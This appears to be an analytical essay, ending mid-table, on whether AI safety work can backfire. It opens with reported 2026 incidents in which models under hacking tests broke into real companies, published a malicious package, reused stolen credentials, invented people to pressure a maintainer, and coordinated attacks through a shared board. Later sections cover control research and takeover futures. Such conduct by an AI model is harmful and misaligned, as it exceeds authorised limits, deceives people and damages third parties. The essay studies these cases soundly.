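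Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target and got into a database of live records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

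In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its models internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs in late July. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

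### Would it have happened without the tests?

If testing for dangerous capabilities is safety work, these break-ins are side effects of it. But the tests are responsible for less harm if the same models would have done similar things in ordinary use.

The particular break-ins of 2026 almost certainly would not have happened without the tests. The testers had removed the usual filters, told the models to attack something and, in many cases, set tasks with no legitimate solution. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls hacking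 tests "unusually likely" to produce such behaviour, because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and developers run them thousands of times.

OpenAI's agents had shown the tendency behind the break-ins before the tests. In May, during ordinary training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open, and the agent tried to break through the software store to reach them. Later that month, in research unrelated to the July breach, agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed and used those users' accounts to create a repository on the site. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for this kind of shortcut.

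An experiment by Anthropic supports this explanation. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model without this training didn't misbehave to the same degree, nor did several of the company's released models.

In July, Anthropic said its own incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 did something severely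 harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

A properly sealed sandbox would therefore have prevented Anthropic's break-ins without removing the tendency that caused them. The company still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The scan of 481 million transcripts supports this, since it included many tests and training runs unrelated to hacking. But developers would have trained these models whether or not anyone tested them for hacking, and later models will be more capable. Without the tests, a similar accident might well have happened later, during training or everyday research.

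### How often do tests go wrong?

These reports show that a safety test can harm outsiders, but they provide very little evidence of how often this happens. The table gives the share of runs in which a model acted against real targets. The AISI figures for each model are calculated from AISI's totals.

| Tests | Runs reviewed | Runs with an incident | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's July review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
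| AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 | 1 | 3% |

The overall share at AISI is about 1,900 times Anthropic's. Much of the difference is probably because AISI gave every model an open internet connection and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. Neither figure is a sensible estimate for a different kind of test, let alone for ordinary use. The alignment researcher's test for hidden goals, for example, might never involve hacking or an internet connection.

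OpenAI's case is even harder to turn into a rate. Counting the 700 attacking agents as 700 accidents would be misleading, because they shared a message board and copied one another. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board on the main day of the attack quickly joined in. This is an extreme case of correlated side effects. Ten thousand agents that can communicate may cause no accidents for months and then one very large one.

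The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and companies that never search their records won't find incidents to report. Outside investigators have so far had limited access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They didn't investigate whether there had been similar incidents, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts.

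### The caution that followed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and five days later halted all training and use of the research model and others derived from it. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

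Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. It also paused outside testing of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed the tests and most of the training under new rules. Outside testers must now check that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, tell the model what is off limits and watch each run live.

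These precautions are close to what AI control researchers want, and the breach also changed some people's minds, including Amodei's. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in a post for Planned Obsolescence. The ExploitGym scores were unlikely to have as much influence, so the accident may have reduced p more than the test would have if it had gone to plan.

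In this case, a safety test brought a failure forward to a time when the models could do only limited damage, which is the opposite of the postponed failure that Cappelen and colleagues fear. If developers remember the lesson, the next failure may be less severe or may not happen.

However, some of the caution would have come anyway. In April, three months before the breach, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month to repair them. The same month, it began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Amodei had a second reason for slowing down, unrelated to Hugging Face.

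The response may also have raised the risk in some ways. While Anthropic's external tests were on hold, outsiders had fewer chances to find dangers in its unreleased models. Strict rules could permanently discourage small testing groups that can't afford constant monitoring. Officials could conclude that safety testers are a hazard, or that companies need closer supervision. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could force it to reveal more, or lead other companies to disclose less. OpenAI expects criminals to copy the use of cooperating agents, and the publicity may have given some of them the idea sooner.

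A small change in the estimates can reverse the result. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the lessons last and lower p by 100 microdooms, and a 70 per cent chance that they fade while the new obstacles to outside testing remain and raise p by 50. The breach then raises p by 5 microdooms on average. If the chance that the lessons last is 40 per cent, the breach lowers p by 10 on average. No one could tell from an incident report which estimate is right, because that depends on what companies do over the next several years and on what they would have done if the sandbox had held.

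Even if the breach lowered the risk of catastrophe, that doesn't justify careless testing. Researchers could have learned of the same tendencies from a sealed test with no victims, as Anthropic later did with its simulated copy. It is less certain that anyone would have acted on the results. OpenAI's staff had already watched agents take over an internal system in early July. No outsider had complained then, and the hacking tests were running again within two days.

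## What researchers say about the chance of doing harm

Experiments and incident reports cannot measure how often safety work does more harm than good, so the remaining evidence is the judgment of the people who do it.

### The FAR AI interviews

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, which was published by FAR AI, a nonprofit that does alignment research. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, well before the break-ins of 2026, and some of the experts may have changed their minds since.

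McLean asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, and whether it could backfire. He often narrowed the second question to whether it could speed up capabilities, and he doesn't report how many people said yes. Many of them objected to the question, saying that all useful safety research could in principle advance capabilities and that the alternative was to do none. This objection is weak because researchers can choose safety projects that advance capabilities less, as Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest.

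Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, had a better answer. She thinks work that only makes AI more powerful does harm, but work that greatly improves people's understanding and control of AI is worth doing even if it also speeds up progress. She compared AI developers to people driving in fog among piles of gold and hidden spikes, with a cliff at the end. If someone clears the fog, the drivers will go faster towards the gold, but if no one does, they will hit the spikes or go over the cliff. The interviews persuaded McLean, who had worried about speeding up AI progress in this way, that better understanding of AI is good on average.

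Another interviewee, Ben Cottier, said that regulation could backfire by slowing careful countries and letting a reckless one build general AI first. Holly Elmore, who favours public campaigning, accepted that it might make AI safety a partisan issue but thought the benefits were larger.

McLean also asked what big mistakes the AI safety movement had made. The table shows how many of the 17 respondents raised each mistake. Not everyone discussed every subject, so more may have agreed.

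| Mistake | People who raised it |
|---|---:|
| Relying too much on abstract theory | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the public | 6 |
| Helping to create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Being too close to the AI companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting public outreach and policy | 3 |

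Some mistakes may do no harm. Researchers who spent years on theory that nobody used achieved little, but they may have left the risk unchanged. The five who regretted the three companies were describing a harmful side effect. One of them, Daniel Filan, compared it to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Another interviewee thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT got policymakers interested in AI. Adam Gleave, FAR AI's chief executive, gave the harshest verdict, saying the movement "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

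The numbers don't represent the whole field. McLean chose people for their seniority and variety, and partly by whom he could reach. Nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available, although several interviewees criticised it. Everyone he asked took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Two of the participants listed in *Big Picture AI Safety* are from FAR AI itself. Four interviewees complained that people in the field defer too much to a few leaders. If they are right, agreement among the 17 interviewees is weaker evidence than it would be if each had formed their view independently.

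### Karnofsky's odds

Holden Karnofsky gave odds in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025 and 80,000 Hours released in October as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, and had joined Anthropic earlier that year. His wife was Anthropic's president and a co-founder, which gave him a big financial stake in the company.

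Wiblin asked whether people doing concrete safety work could be 60 per cent confident that it helps, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said they were "worse than 51/49", though still slightly better than even. He thinks people always overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and that the more they learn about the relevant considerations, the closer their odds will get to even. Most of the reasons he gave are side effects:

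- A promising alignment method could draw people away from another approach that would have worked.
- A method that works could give people a false sense of security, a worry close to Wei Dai's about early release.
- Better control over AI could help a malicious group to seize power.
- Almost any work on AI influences policy, and most policy makes power over AI either more concentrated or less, which could be bad in either case.
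- A researcher could annoy the wrong person at the wrong time.

Another of his reasons is that alignment research could do harm by succeeding. AIs that took over might be wiser or kinder than people, and people who kept control might deliberately cause a lot of suffering.

Karnofsky's odds also depend on how far ahead he looks, and he was talking about people who want to improve the next several billion years. When Wiblin suggested that 60 to 40 was reasonable for the next 20 to 50 years, Karnofsky said he would probably agree that such odds become more reasonable as the scope gets smaller. If one counts all future generations, he thinks the odds for bednets are also very close to even. His figure covers everything that follows from a safety project, including whatever people do after they avoid a catastrophe, so it doesn't mean that the project has a 49 per cent chance of raising p.

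Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on. He described the odds as "51/49 on maybe the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity". But because he is so unsure whether his work will do good or harm, he doesn't think working on AI is many orders of magnitude better than working on other causes. He advises people who want a smaller but more reliable benefit to consider global poverty or farm animal welfare.

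His odds go against his own interest, since he admits that his job may do harm, but they also help to excuse it. If nearly everything people do about AI has close to an even chance of doing harm, a job at a company that builds powerful AI looks little worse than a job at a nonprofit. He also argues that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of other developers don't believe in the risks or may not care about them. That may be true, but it is convenient for an Anthropic employee. It also makes Cotra's case for helping people see what lies ahead less reassuring, since some developers wouldn't slow down even if they could see the danger.

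### Why near-even odds can still favour the work

The probability that a project does harm is different from its expected value. Suppose a project has a 51 per cent chance of lowering p by 100 microdooms and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by 100. On average it lowers p by

0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2 microdooms.

If averting one microdoom saves the lives of 8,000 people alive today in expectation, the project would save 16,000, although it is almost as likely to do harm as good.

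The result depends on how large the possible benefit and harm are, as well as on their probabilities:

| Chance of lowering p | Reduction if it helps | Increase if it harms | Average reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 51% | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 51% | 300 | 100 | 104 |
| 51% | 100 | 105 | −0.45 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | −1 |

At odds of 51 to 49, a harm only 5 per cent larger than the benefit makes the project harmful on average. The project in the last row helps nine times out of ten but is still harmful on average, because its rare failures do much more harm than its successes do good. Karnofsky gives the odds but not the sizes of the benefit and the harm, so we can't tell from his figure alone whether safety work does more good than harm on average.

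Wiblin added that most safety work probably won't matter in the end. If the project in the first row had a 98 per cent chance of changing nothing, and otherwise had odds of 51 to 49 of doing good rather than harm, its chance of doing harm would fall to just under 1 per cent and its average reduction in risk to 0.04 microdooms. This removes some of the apparent conflict with Christiano, who thinks people should worry more that their work won't matter than that it will do harm. Karnofsky can be right about the odds when work matters even if Christiano is right that it usually doesn't. They still disagree about how large accidental harms are likely to be.

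Wiblin also found it hard to believe that doubling every kind of safety work would have only a 51 per cent chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better, because the errors of many people partly average out. Suppose 10,000 researchers each have a 51 per cent chance of lowering p by one unit and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by one. If their results are independent, the expected total reduction in p is 200 units, with a standard deviation of 100, so the field has about a 98 per cent chance of doing good.

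But this averaging helps less when results are correlated, as is also true for a funder who supports many projects. If each pair of results has a correlation of just 0.01, the chance of doing good falls to about 58 per cent, and a larger field would not raise it. Karnofsky assumes that some researchers' results are unrelated and that others tend to cancel out, for instance when people push policy in opposite directions. Researchers who work for the same few companies and depend on the same reputation may instead succeed or fail together.

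### Losing control and concentrating power

Karnofsky worries that measures against one danger can make another worse. Helen Toner discussed the main example with 80,000 Hours in November 2025, when she was interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. As an OpenAI board member in 2023, she voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

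People who fear losing control of AI often want only a few organisations to build it, because a few developers can agree to slow down more easily than ten can, and governments can supervise them more easily. Toner understands this reasoning, but she says that when a very small group controls an extremely powerful technology, it has historically been really bad for everyone else. Well-meant regulation could also concentrate control of AI if its requirements are so strict that new companies can't enter the industry.

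Toner thinks the dangers of concentrating power over AI and of giving everyone access to the most powerful AI could both be high, a view she calls more pessimistic than either side's. She doesn't conclude that everyone should have access, but she argues that people who want to concentrate power should at least be alarmed by their own proposal and should work out how to spread the power out again afterwards. She complains that AI safety advocates have often treated concentration as the solution. When Wiblin replied that this had changed quite a bit in recent years, Toner agreed but still thought the assumption was common.

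She gave no odds that safety work does harm, but her argument helps identify which projects carry this risk. She favours measures that should help in many futures, such as more disclosure by AI companies, more technical expertise in government, better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and more research into how AI systems work.

Wiblin thinks that most technical safety research reduces one of the two dangers without increasing the other, and that some of it reduces both. In one of his examples, which closely resembles the alignment researcher's project, a test for hidden goals could also detect a secret loyalty that someone trained into a model to seize power. If so, one of her side effects would be an important benefit. A method that makes models obey whoever controls them is more dangerous, because it would work as well for an aspiring dictator as for a careful company.

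### A list of possible harms

Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes Karnofsky's odds and then lists eight kinds of harm that he takes seriously. Some are familiar, including faster capabilities, political polarisation and a false sense of security. Others are less often discussed:

- A takeover by people might be worse than a takeover by AI, and much safety work makes the first more likely relative to the second.
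- AI systems might come to resent developers' attempts to control them.
- AI systems might have interests that matter morally. Controlling them could then be a serious wrong, and preventing human extinction would be less valuable.
- As the safety field becomes larger and more professional, its members might become less honest or reason less well.

The list doesn't include the sizes of the eight harms or any matching benefits, and a single large benefit could outweigh all eight. Schmied puts the chance that AI safety has done more good than harm so far at "maybe 60%", but says he hasn't considered the question properly and could easily change his mind. Karnofsky's lower figure doesn't contradict this, because it is about what one person's choices will do over billions of years rather than the whole field's record so far.

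Most of the critical comments under the post proposed further harms. One reader pointed out that AI might be safer than the field believes, in which case safety work may have delayed great benefits, or prevented them if a pause turns into a ban. Schmied answered that delay matters little over the very long run, and that a permanent ban is unlikely because groups that want growth would eventually prevail. Another reader thought that fear of catastrophe might drive people to violence, and that people focused on AI might neglect more pressing threats. Schmied found these worries interesting but probably not major.

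A commenter raised the most fundamental objection, which is also DiGiovanni's, that the known effects on such a list are a biased sample, so even a favourable balance among them would be poor evidence about the unknown effects. Schmied thought people know enough to make some reasonable guesses, but he didn't defend this in detail.

### What a survey could add

No published survey appears to measure how likely AI safety researchers think it is that their own work does net harm. The large surveys cover other topics. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, for example, machine-learning researchers estimated in 2022 how good or bad the long-run effect of human-level AI would be. Their answers don't show whether safety work reduces the danger.

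In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, alignment researchers generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of advancing capabilities. They presumably believe the benefits can outweigh this side effect, but their answers don't show how often.

The organisers of a better survey would ask respondents for the chance that a project lowers p, raises it or leaves it unchanged, and for the likely size of the change in each direction. They would specify a period, ask separately about the respondent's own work and the field as a whole, and include people who left the field because they thought it was doing harm. People who stay have salaries, reputations and friendships that depend on the work being worthwhile, and they have probably heard the arguments in its favour more often.

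Even honest, well-chosen respondents would have had no practice at this kind of estimate. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. A researcher won't find out whether her test lowered p, even if humanity avoids a catastrophe. She could get feedback on smaller predictions, such as whether any company will adopt the test within a year, or whether engineers will use it to make models more capable. If she often got these wrong, she would have good reason to distrust her estimate of the total effect. But even if she got them right, she would still be guessing how much each change affects the risk.

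## Deciding with a range of probabilities

People who have closely studied the side effects of safety work still disagree widely about their size. Habryka's estimate of how much ChatGPT sped up AI was several times Christiano's. The harm from each lost week is even less certain. Calculating an expected value requires choosing one probability for each possibility, or averaging several with weights that are also guesses. Some philosophers think the evidence is too poor to justify either choice. They would keep the whole range of probabilities and ask which decisions stay the same across it.

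### Imprecise credences

A credence is a degree of belief. On the standard view, a rational person has a single probability function, which assigns one number to each possibility. A person with imprecise credences has a set of such functions.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) borrows an example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The probability of drawing a red ball is exactly one third, but the probability of drawing a black one could be anything from zero to two thirds. A person with imprecise credences therefore keeps a set of probability functions that covers that range.

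For the alignment researcher, each probability function combines one set of answers to questions that nobody can settle, such as how likely a developer is to use her test and how much the test will reassure legislators. Joining the project has a single expected value under each function, and a range of expected values across all the functions.

The online essay *Should you go with your best guess?* treats suspended judgment as the mark of an imprecise belief, so a person with such a belief has no favourite number within the range. Someone with a shaky best guess, who says "30 per cent, but I might think differently tomorrow", still has a favourite number and can act on it.

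Ignorance doesn't always require a range of probabilities. Mogensen takes an example from the philosopher James Joyce in which someone draws a coin at random from an urn. Every coin in the urn that favours one side has a counterpart that favours the other side equally strongly. Nobody knows which way the drawn coin leans, but the probability of each side is exactly one half because the urn is symmetrical, much as the matched stories were in Greaves's example of helping an old lady across the road.

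The researcher's evidence has no such symmetry. In the earlier example of measures that put AI in fewer hands, the work did good if the baseline risk of losing control was 50 per cent and harm if it was 0.1 per cent. If she can't rule out either baseline, her set contains one function under which the work helps and another under which it does harm.

### The maximality rule

Different probability functions in a set may rank the same options differently, so a decision maker can't simply choose the option with the highest expected value. One alternative rule is maximality, which counts one option as better than another only if its expected value is higher under every function in the set. It permits any option that no alternative beats in this way. If the functions rank two options differently, neither is better, but they aren't equally good either. A small improvement to one of two equally good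 options would make it the better one, but if each option is far ahead under some function, a small improvement to one still leaves neither better.

Suppose her direct effect averts between 1 and 5 microdooms, and her side effects are worth between −0.5 and +0.5, where positive numbers mean less risk. If her set includes every combination, the lowest total is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so joining is better than declining under every function in it. If the side effects could instead be worth anything from −10 to +10, the total would run from −9 to +15, and maximality would permit either choice.

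Making the test twice as effective wouldn't help her decide, because the total would still range from −8 to +20. She could decide if someone showed that the side effects were no worse than −0.9. So studying side effects can settle a choice even when improving the safety method wouldn't.

Side effects may also grow with the direct effect, since companies make more use of a method that works well. Suppose the direct effect is a benefit b and the side effects do harm equal to k times b, for a total of b(1 − k). If k is never more than 0.6, at least 40 per cent of the benefit remains, so joining is better under every function. The side effects can do as much as 3 microdooms of harm, three times the smallest possible benefit, but only when the benefit is 5. If k can reach 1.5, the project does harm under some functions, and a larger b makes the worst case worse.

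| Direct effect | Side effects | Lowest total | Highest total | Better under every function? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 to 5 | −0.5 to +0.5 | +0.5 | +5.5 | Yes |
| 1 to 5 | −10 to +10 | −9 | +15 | No |
| 1 to 5 | Harm of 0 to 0.6 times the direct effect | +0.4 | +5 | Yes |
| 1 to 5 | Harm of 0 to 1.5 times the direct effect | −2.5 | +5 | No |
| 100 to 500 | Harm of 0 to 1.5 times the direct effect | −250 | +500 | No |

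A critic therefore has to defend at least one function on which k is greater than 1. It isn't enough to point out that the benefit and the harm are both very uncertain.

The rule becomes stranger with more than two options. DiGiovanni points out that a project can be better than doing nothing under every function without being preferable to a riskier project. In the table's first row, joining is always better than declining. But if a lobbying campaign is worth between −9 and +15, it is better than joining under some functions and worse under others, so under the rule the researcher has no reason to prefer joining. Joining can also stop being better than declining under every function if it displaces the campaign. Suppose a colleague would have run the campaign but joins the alignment team because she does. Under a function that values the campaign at +15, her joining loses far more than it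 gains.

### Other rules for choosing

Mogensen compares maximality with two other rules. One of them, the liberal rule, permits an option only if it ranks first on at least one probability function. Suppose the researcher has two functions. Joining the project is worth +3 on the first and −2 on the second, campaigning for slower AI development is worth −2 and +3, and staying in her present job is worth zero on both. The liberal rule forbids her to stay, because staying doesn't rank first on either function. Maximality allows it, because no single alternative is better than staying on both.

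This matters for critics who think safety work is too risky and would rather people did something unrelated. If safety work does harm because it speeds up AI, then slowing AI down should do good, and doing nothing looks like a poor compromise. Mogensen similarly argues that, on a probability function where bednets do harm by increasing the population, family planning is presumably a better choice than an unrelated charity. He adds that it isn't obvious whether a reliable alternative exists in such cases, since many sensible-looking projects achieve nothing or make things worse.

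The other rule, Γ-maxmin, picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Mogensen thinks that rationality may allow such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. Despite its pessimism, the rule can favour safety work. In the example with two baselines, expected value is lowest when the baseline risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent, and at that baseline the project helps. A pessimist who wants the worst expected future to be as good as possible should therefore join, but one who wants to avoid personally making things worse should decline, because the project does net harm at the low baseline. Greaves and MacAskill think that if altruists are averse to unknown probabilities at all, they should care about the state of the world and not about the difference they make themselves.

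Maximality can also permit someone to turn down a guaranteed profit, a well-known flaw that Mogensen illustrates with an example by Adam Elga. Someone is offered two bets in quick succession. The first pays $15 if an event doesn't happen and costs $10 if it does. The second has the same payoffs reversed, so taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the person's probabilities for the event run from 20 to 80 per cent, each bet has an expected value between −$5 and +$10, so maximality permits refusing them one after the other.

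Funders could make the same mistake if they judge projects one at a time. Suppose two projects each avert 1 microdoom by the intended route, but one concentrates control of AI and the other spreads it out. If concentrating control could do anything from adding 10 microdooms to averting 10, and spreading it has exactly the opposite effect, neither project is clearly better than nothing. Together they avert 2 microdooms under every probability function, because their side effects cancel. Real side effects won't cancel exactly, but funders can still narrow the range by supporting projects whose side effects work in opposite directions.

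### Mogensen's comparison of two charities

Mogensen uses maximality to question a judgment that most effective altruists consider easy: that it is better to give to the Against Malaria Foundation than to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Make-A-Wish arranges treats for critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bednets, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved a young child's life for around $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people who want to do the most good should give to charities that save lives.

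Mogensen argues that a donor who cares equally about everyone, present and future, need not agree. Nearly all the difference in expected value between the two donations lies in the distant future. The nets may increase or reduce the population, as in Greaves's version of the example. A larger population may produce more inventions but also puts more strain on the environment. Each of these effects could change the risk of human extinction very slightly. By one of Bostrom's estimates, cutting this risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than all the lives that any charity could save today, so a rise of that size would matter as much. It therefore seems reasonable for a donor's set to include at least one function on which Make-A-Wish does more good. If it does, maximality ranks neither donation above the other.

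Mogensen admits that he can't prove a rational person's probabilities must be so spread out. Philosophers have no accepted theory of how wide a set should be, and he relies largely on intuition. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objects that he never directly argues for maximality over trusting one's intuitions. But he claims only that nobody can rule maximality out, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct.

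He expects work on the far future to face the same problem, since nobody has good evidence that it achieves its ultimate aims. But the argument about bednets doesn't apply directly to AI safety. Bednets aren't meant to reduce extinction risk, so even a minute accidental increase in that risk could outweigh their intended benefits. The alignment researcher's project is meant to reduce the risk, so it does harm overall only if the accidental increase is larger than the intended reduction, which is a much stronger requirement.

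The case for joining weakens if the intended reduction in risk might be zero. If one probability function in her set assigns zero probability to any developer ever using her test in a way that matters, then b is zero on that function, and even the smallest harmful side effect makes joining worse than declining on it. Evidence that safety methods work therefore matters more under maximality than it might seem, because it raises the lowest benefit in the range.

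### Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark

Greaves and MacAskill don't think any plausible degree of imprecision undermines their case for longtermism, which includes work on AI risk. They take no position on whether rational people can have imprecise credences. But they think no reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. They are more confident that nobody could reasonably hold such a function as their only one.

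They get the figure of 0.001 from three very pessimistic assumptions. The expected number of future people is only 10¹⁴, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion of careful spending removes 0.001 per cent of that chance. Multiplying these gives

10¹⁴ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives per $1 billion,

or 0.001 lives per $100. Bednets save 0.025 lives for the same money. With the same population, Greaves and MacAskill's own cautious figures for AI give 100 lives. The benchmark is 100,000 times lower, so their estimate of the benefit could be far too high without AI work falling that far.

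However, every number in the multiplication is positive, so the calculation allows for safety work that achieves almost nothing but not for work that does harm. If the direct effect saves 100 lives per $100 and side effects cancel a fraction k of it, the total is 100(1 − k) lives, which falls to 0.001 when k is 0.99999. On the main estimate, where $100 saves a trillion lives, k would have to be even closer to 1 for the total to fall that far. The enormous margin for error in the size of the benefit therefore provides almost no protection if side effects might slightly exceed it.

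Greaves and MacAskill discuss backfire elsewhere, and say it would be overly pessimistic "to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity". This is believable, but under maximality, one reasonable probability function on which the work does net harm is enough to prevent a ranking. Success could be more likely than backfire even on that function, provided that the backfires were larger.

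### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni thinks such functions are reasonable because people understand the consequences of their actions so poorly. This unawareness means that people have not thought of some possible consequences, or have thought of them only in rough outline. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without considering the value of bringing about the scientific and industrial revolutions sooner.

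DiGiovanni set out his argument in three premises in June 2026. It concerns preferences that rest on impartial altruism, which counts the consequences for everyone, however distant:

- The normative premise is that preferring one action to another on these grounds requires a reason to expect it to have better total consequences. More exactly, people need a reason to expect that idealised versions of themselves, who could add up every possible consequence, would give it a higher expected value. A rule of thumb in its favour is not enough.
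- The conceptual premise is that people whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough have no such reason. They can't say that their idealised selves would rank either action higher, or would rank the two equally.
- The empirical premise is that everyone's understanding of any two actions really is that coarse.

It follows that nobody has impartial grounds for preferring any action to any other. This doesn't count against AI safety in particular, since it gives the researcher no more reason to decline the job than to accept it. DiGiovanni adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

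Evidence about AI safety could make a difference to the empirical premise. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply to DiGiovanni, objects that it is unclear where the line falls between an understanding that is good enough to act on and one that is too coarse. DiGiovanni draws the line where a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. He thinks everyday decisions don't depend on such choices, but attempts to do the most good for the whole future do.

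The hypothesis "misaligned AI takes over" shows how missing details produce a range. In one version the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and in another it leaves humans 1 per cent of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni imagines one probability function that gives these versions 80 and 20 per cent, and a second that reverses the figures. If the paperclip future has a value of zero and the shared future 0.5, the expected value of a takeover is 0.1 under the first function and 0.4 under the second.

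More detailed categories don't solve this, because every extra yes-or-no question doubles their number, and the 1,024 categories produced by ten questions are all still vague. DiGiovanni gives the example of campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, which could prevent terrible cruelty to them or could help a misaligned system win enough human sympathy to take over. Even someone who knew how hard it is to detect feelings in an AI and how the public regards AI rights wouldn't know which effect was larger. He also argues that the effects nobody has thought of don't balance out, which adds to the imprecision.

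### DiGiovanni's model of AI control

DiGiovanni applies the argument to research on AI control. His model has four possible futures. Rogue AI, relatively benevolent people, or relatively malevolent people could lock in their values and start to settle space. The fourth future is anything else, including a war that prevents anyone from Earth from settling space.

Control research changes the probability of each of the four futures. The changes add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The total effect of the research is the sum of each change multiplied by the value of that future. DiGiovanni sets the scale so that a rogue takeover is worth between 0 and 1. Benevolent rule is worth between 0.2 and 2, malevolent rule between −0.5 and 0.1, and anything else between −0.2 and 1.5.

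He works through three pairs of examples. One pair reflects a disagreement about which futures are good. It changes only the value of benevolent rule, from 2 to 0.2, which turns a gain of 0.0058 into a loss of 0.0122. The other two pairs concern side effects. In the table below, control research makes a takeover half a percentage point less likely in one case. In the other, it makes a takeover half a point more likely, perhaps because it makes companies complacent.

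| Future | Value | Change if takeover risk falls | Effect | Change if takeover risk rises | Effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rogue AI | 0 | −0.005 | 0 | +0.005 | 0 |
| Benevolent people | 0.6 | +0.010 | +0.0060 | +0.010 | +0.0060 |
| Malevolent people | −0.1 | +0.005 | −0.0005 | +0.005 | −0.0005 |
| Anything else | 0.5 | −0.010 | −0.0050 | −0.020 | −0.0100 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.0005 | 0 | −0.0045 |

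The total falls by 0.005 because an extra percentage point of probability moves from "anything else", worth 0.5, to a takeover, worth nothing.

But the reversal of the intended effect explains only part of the loss. If control research left the risk of a takeover unchanged and the other 1.5 points still moved from "anything else" to human rule, the total would be −0.002. In this example, the research has to cut the risk of a takeover by 0.4 points to break even. A simpler example would move half a point between rogue AI and benevolent people and change nothing else, giving totals of +0.003 and −0.003. That simpler example fits DiGiovanni's remark that benevolent rule is plausibly the alternative when an intervention prevents or causes a takeover.

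In both of the remaining cases, control research cuts the risk of a takeover by 0.2 points, but the cases differ in which other outcomes become more likely as a result.

| Future | Value | Change if all goes to benevolent people | Effect | Change if most goes elsewhere | Effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rogue AI | 0.1 | −0.0020 | −0.00020 | −0.0020 | −0.00020 |
| Benevolent people | 0.6 | +0.0020 | +0.00120 | +0.0004 | +0.00024 |
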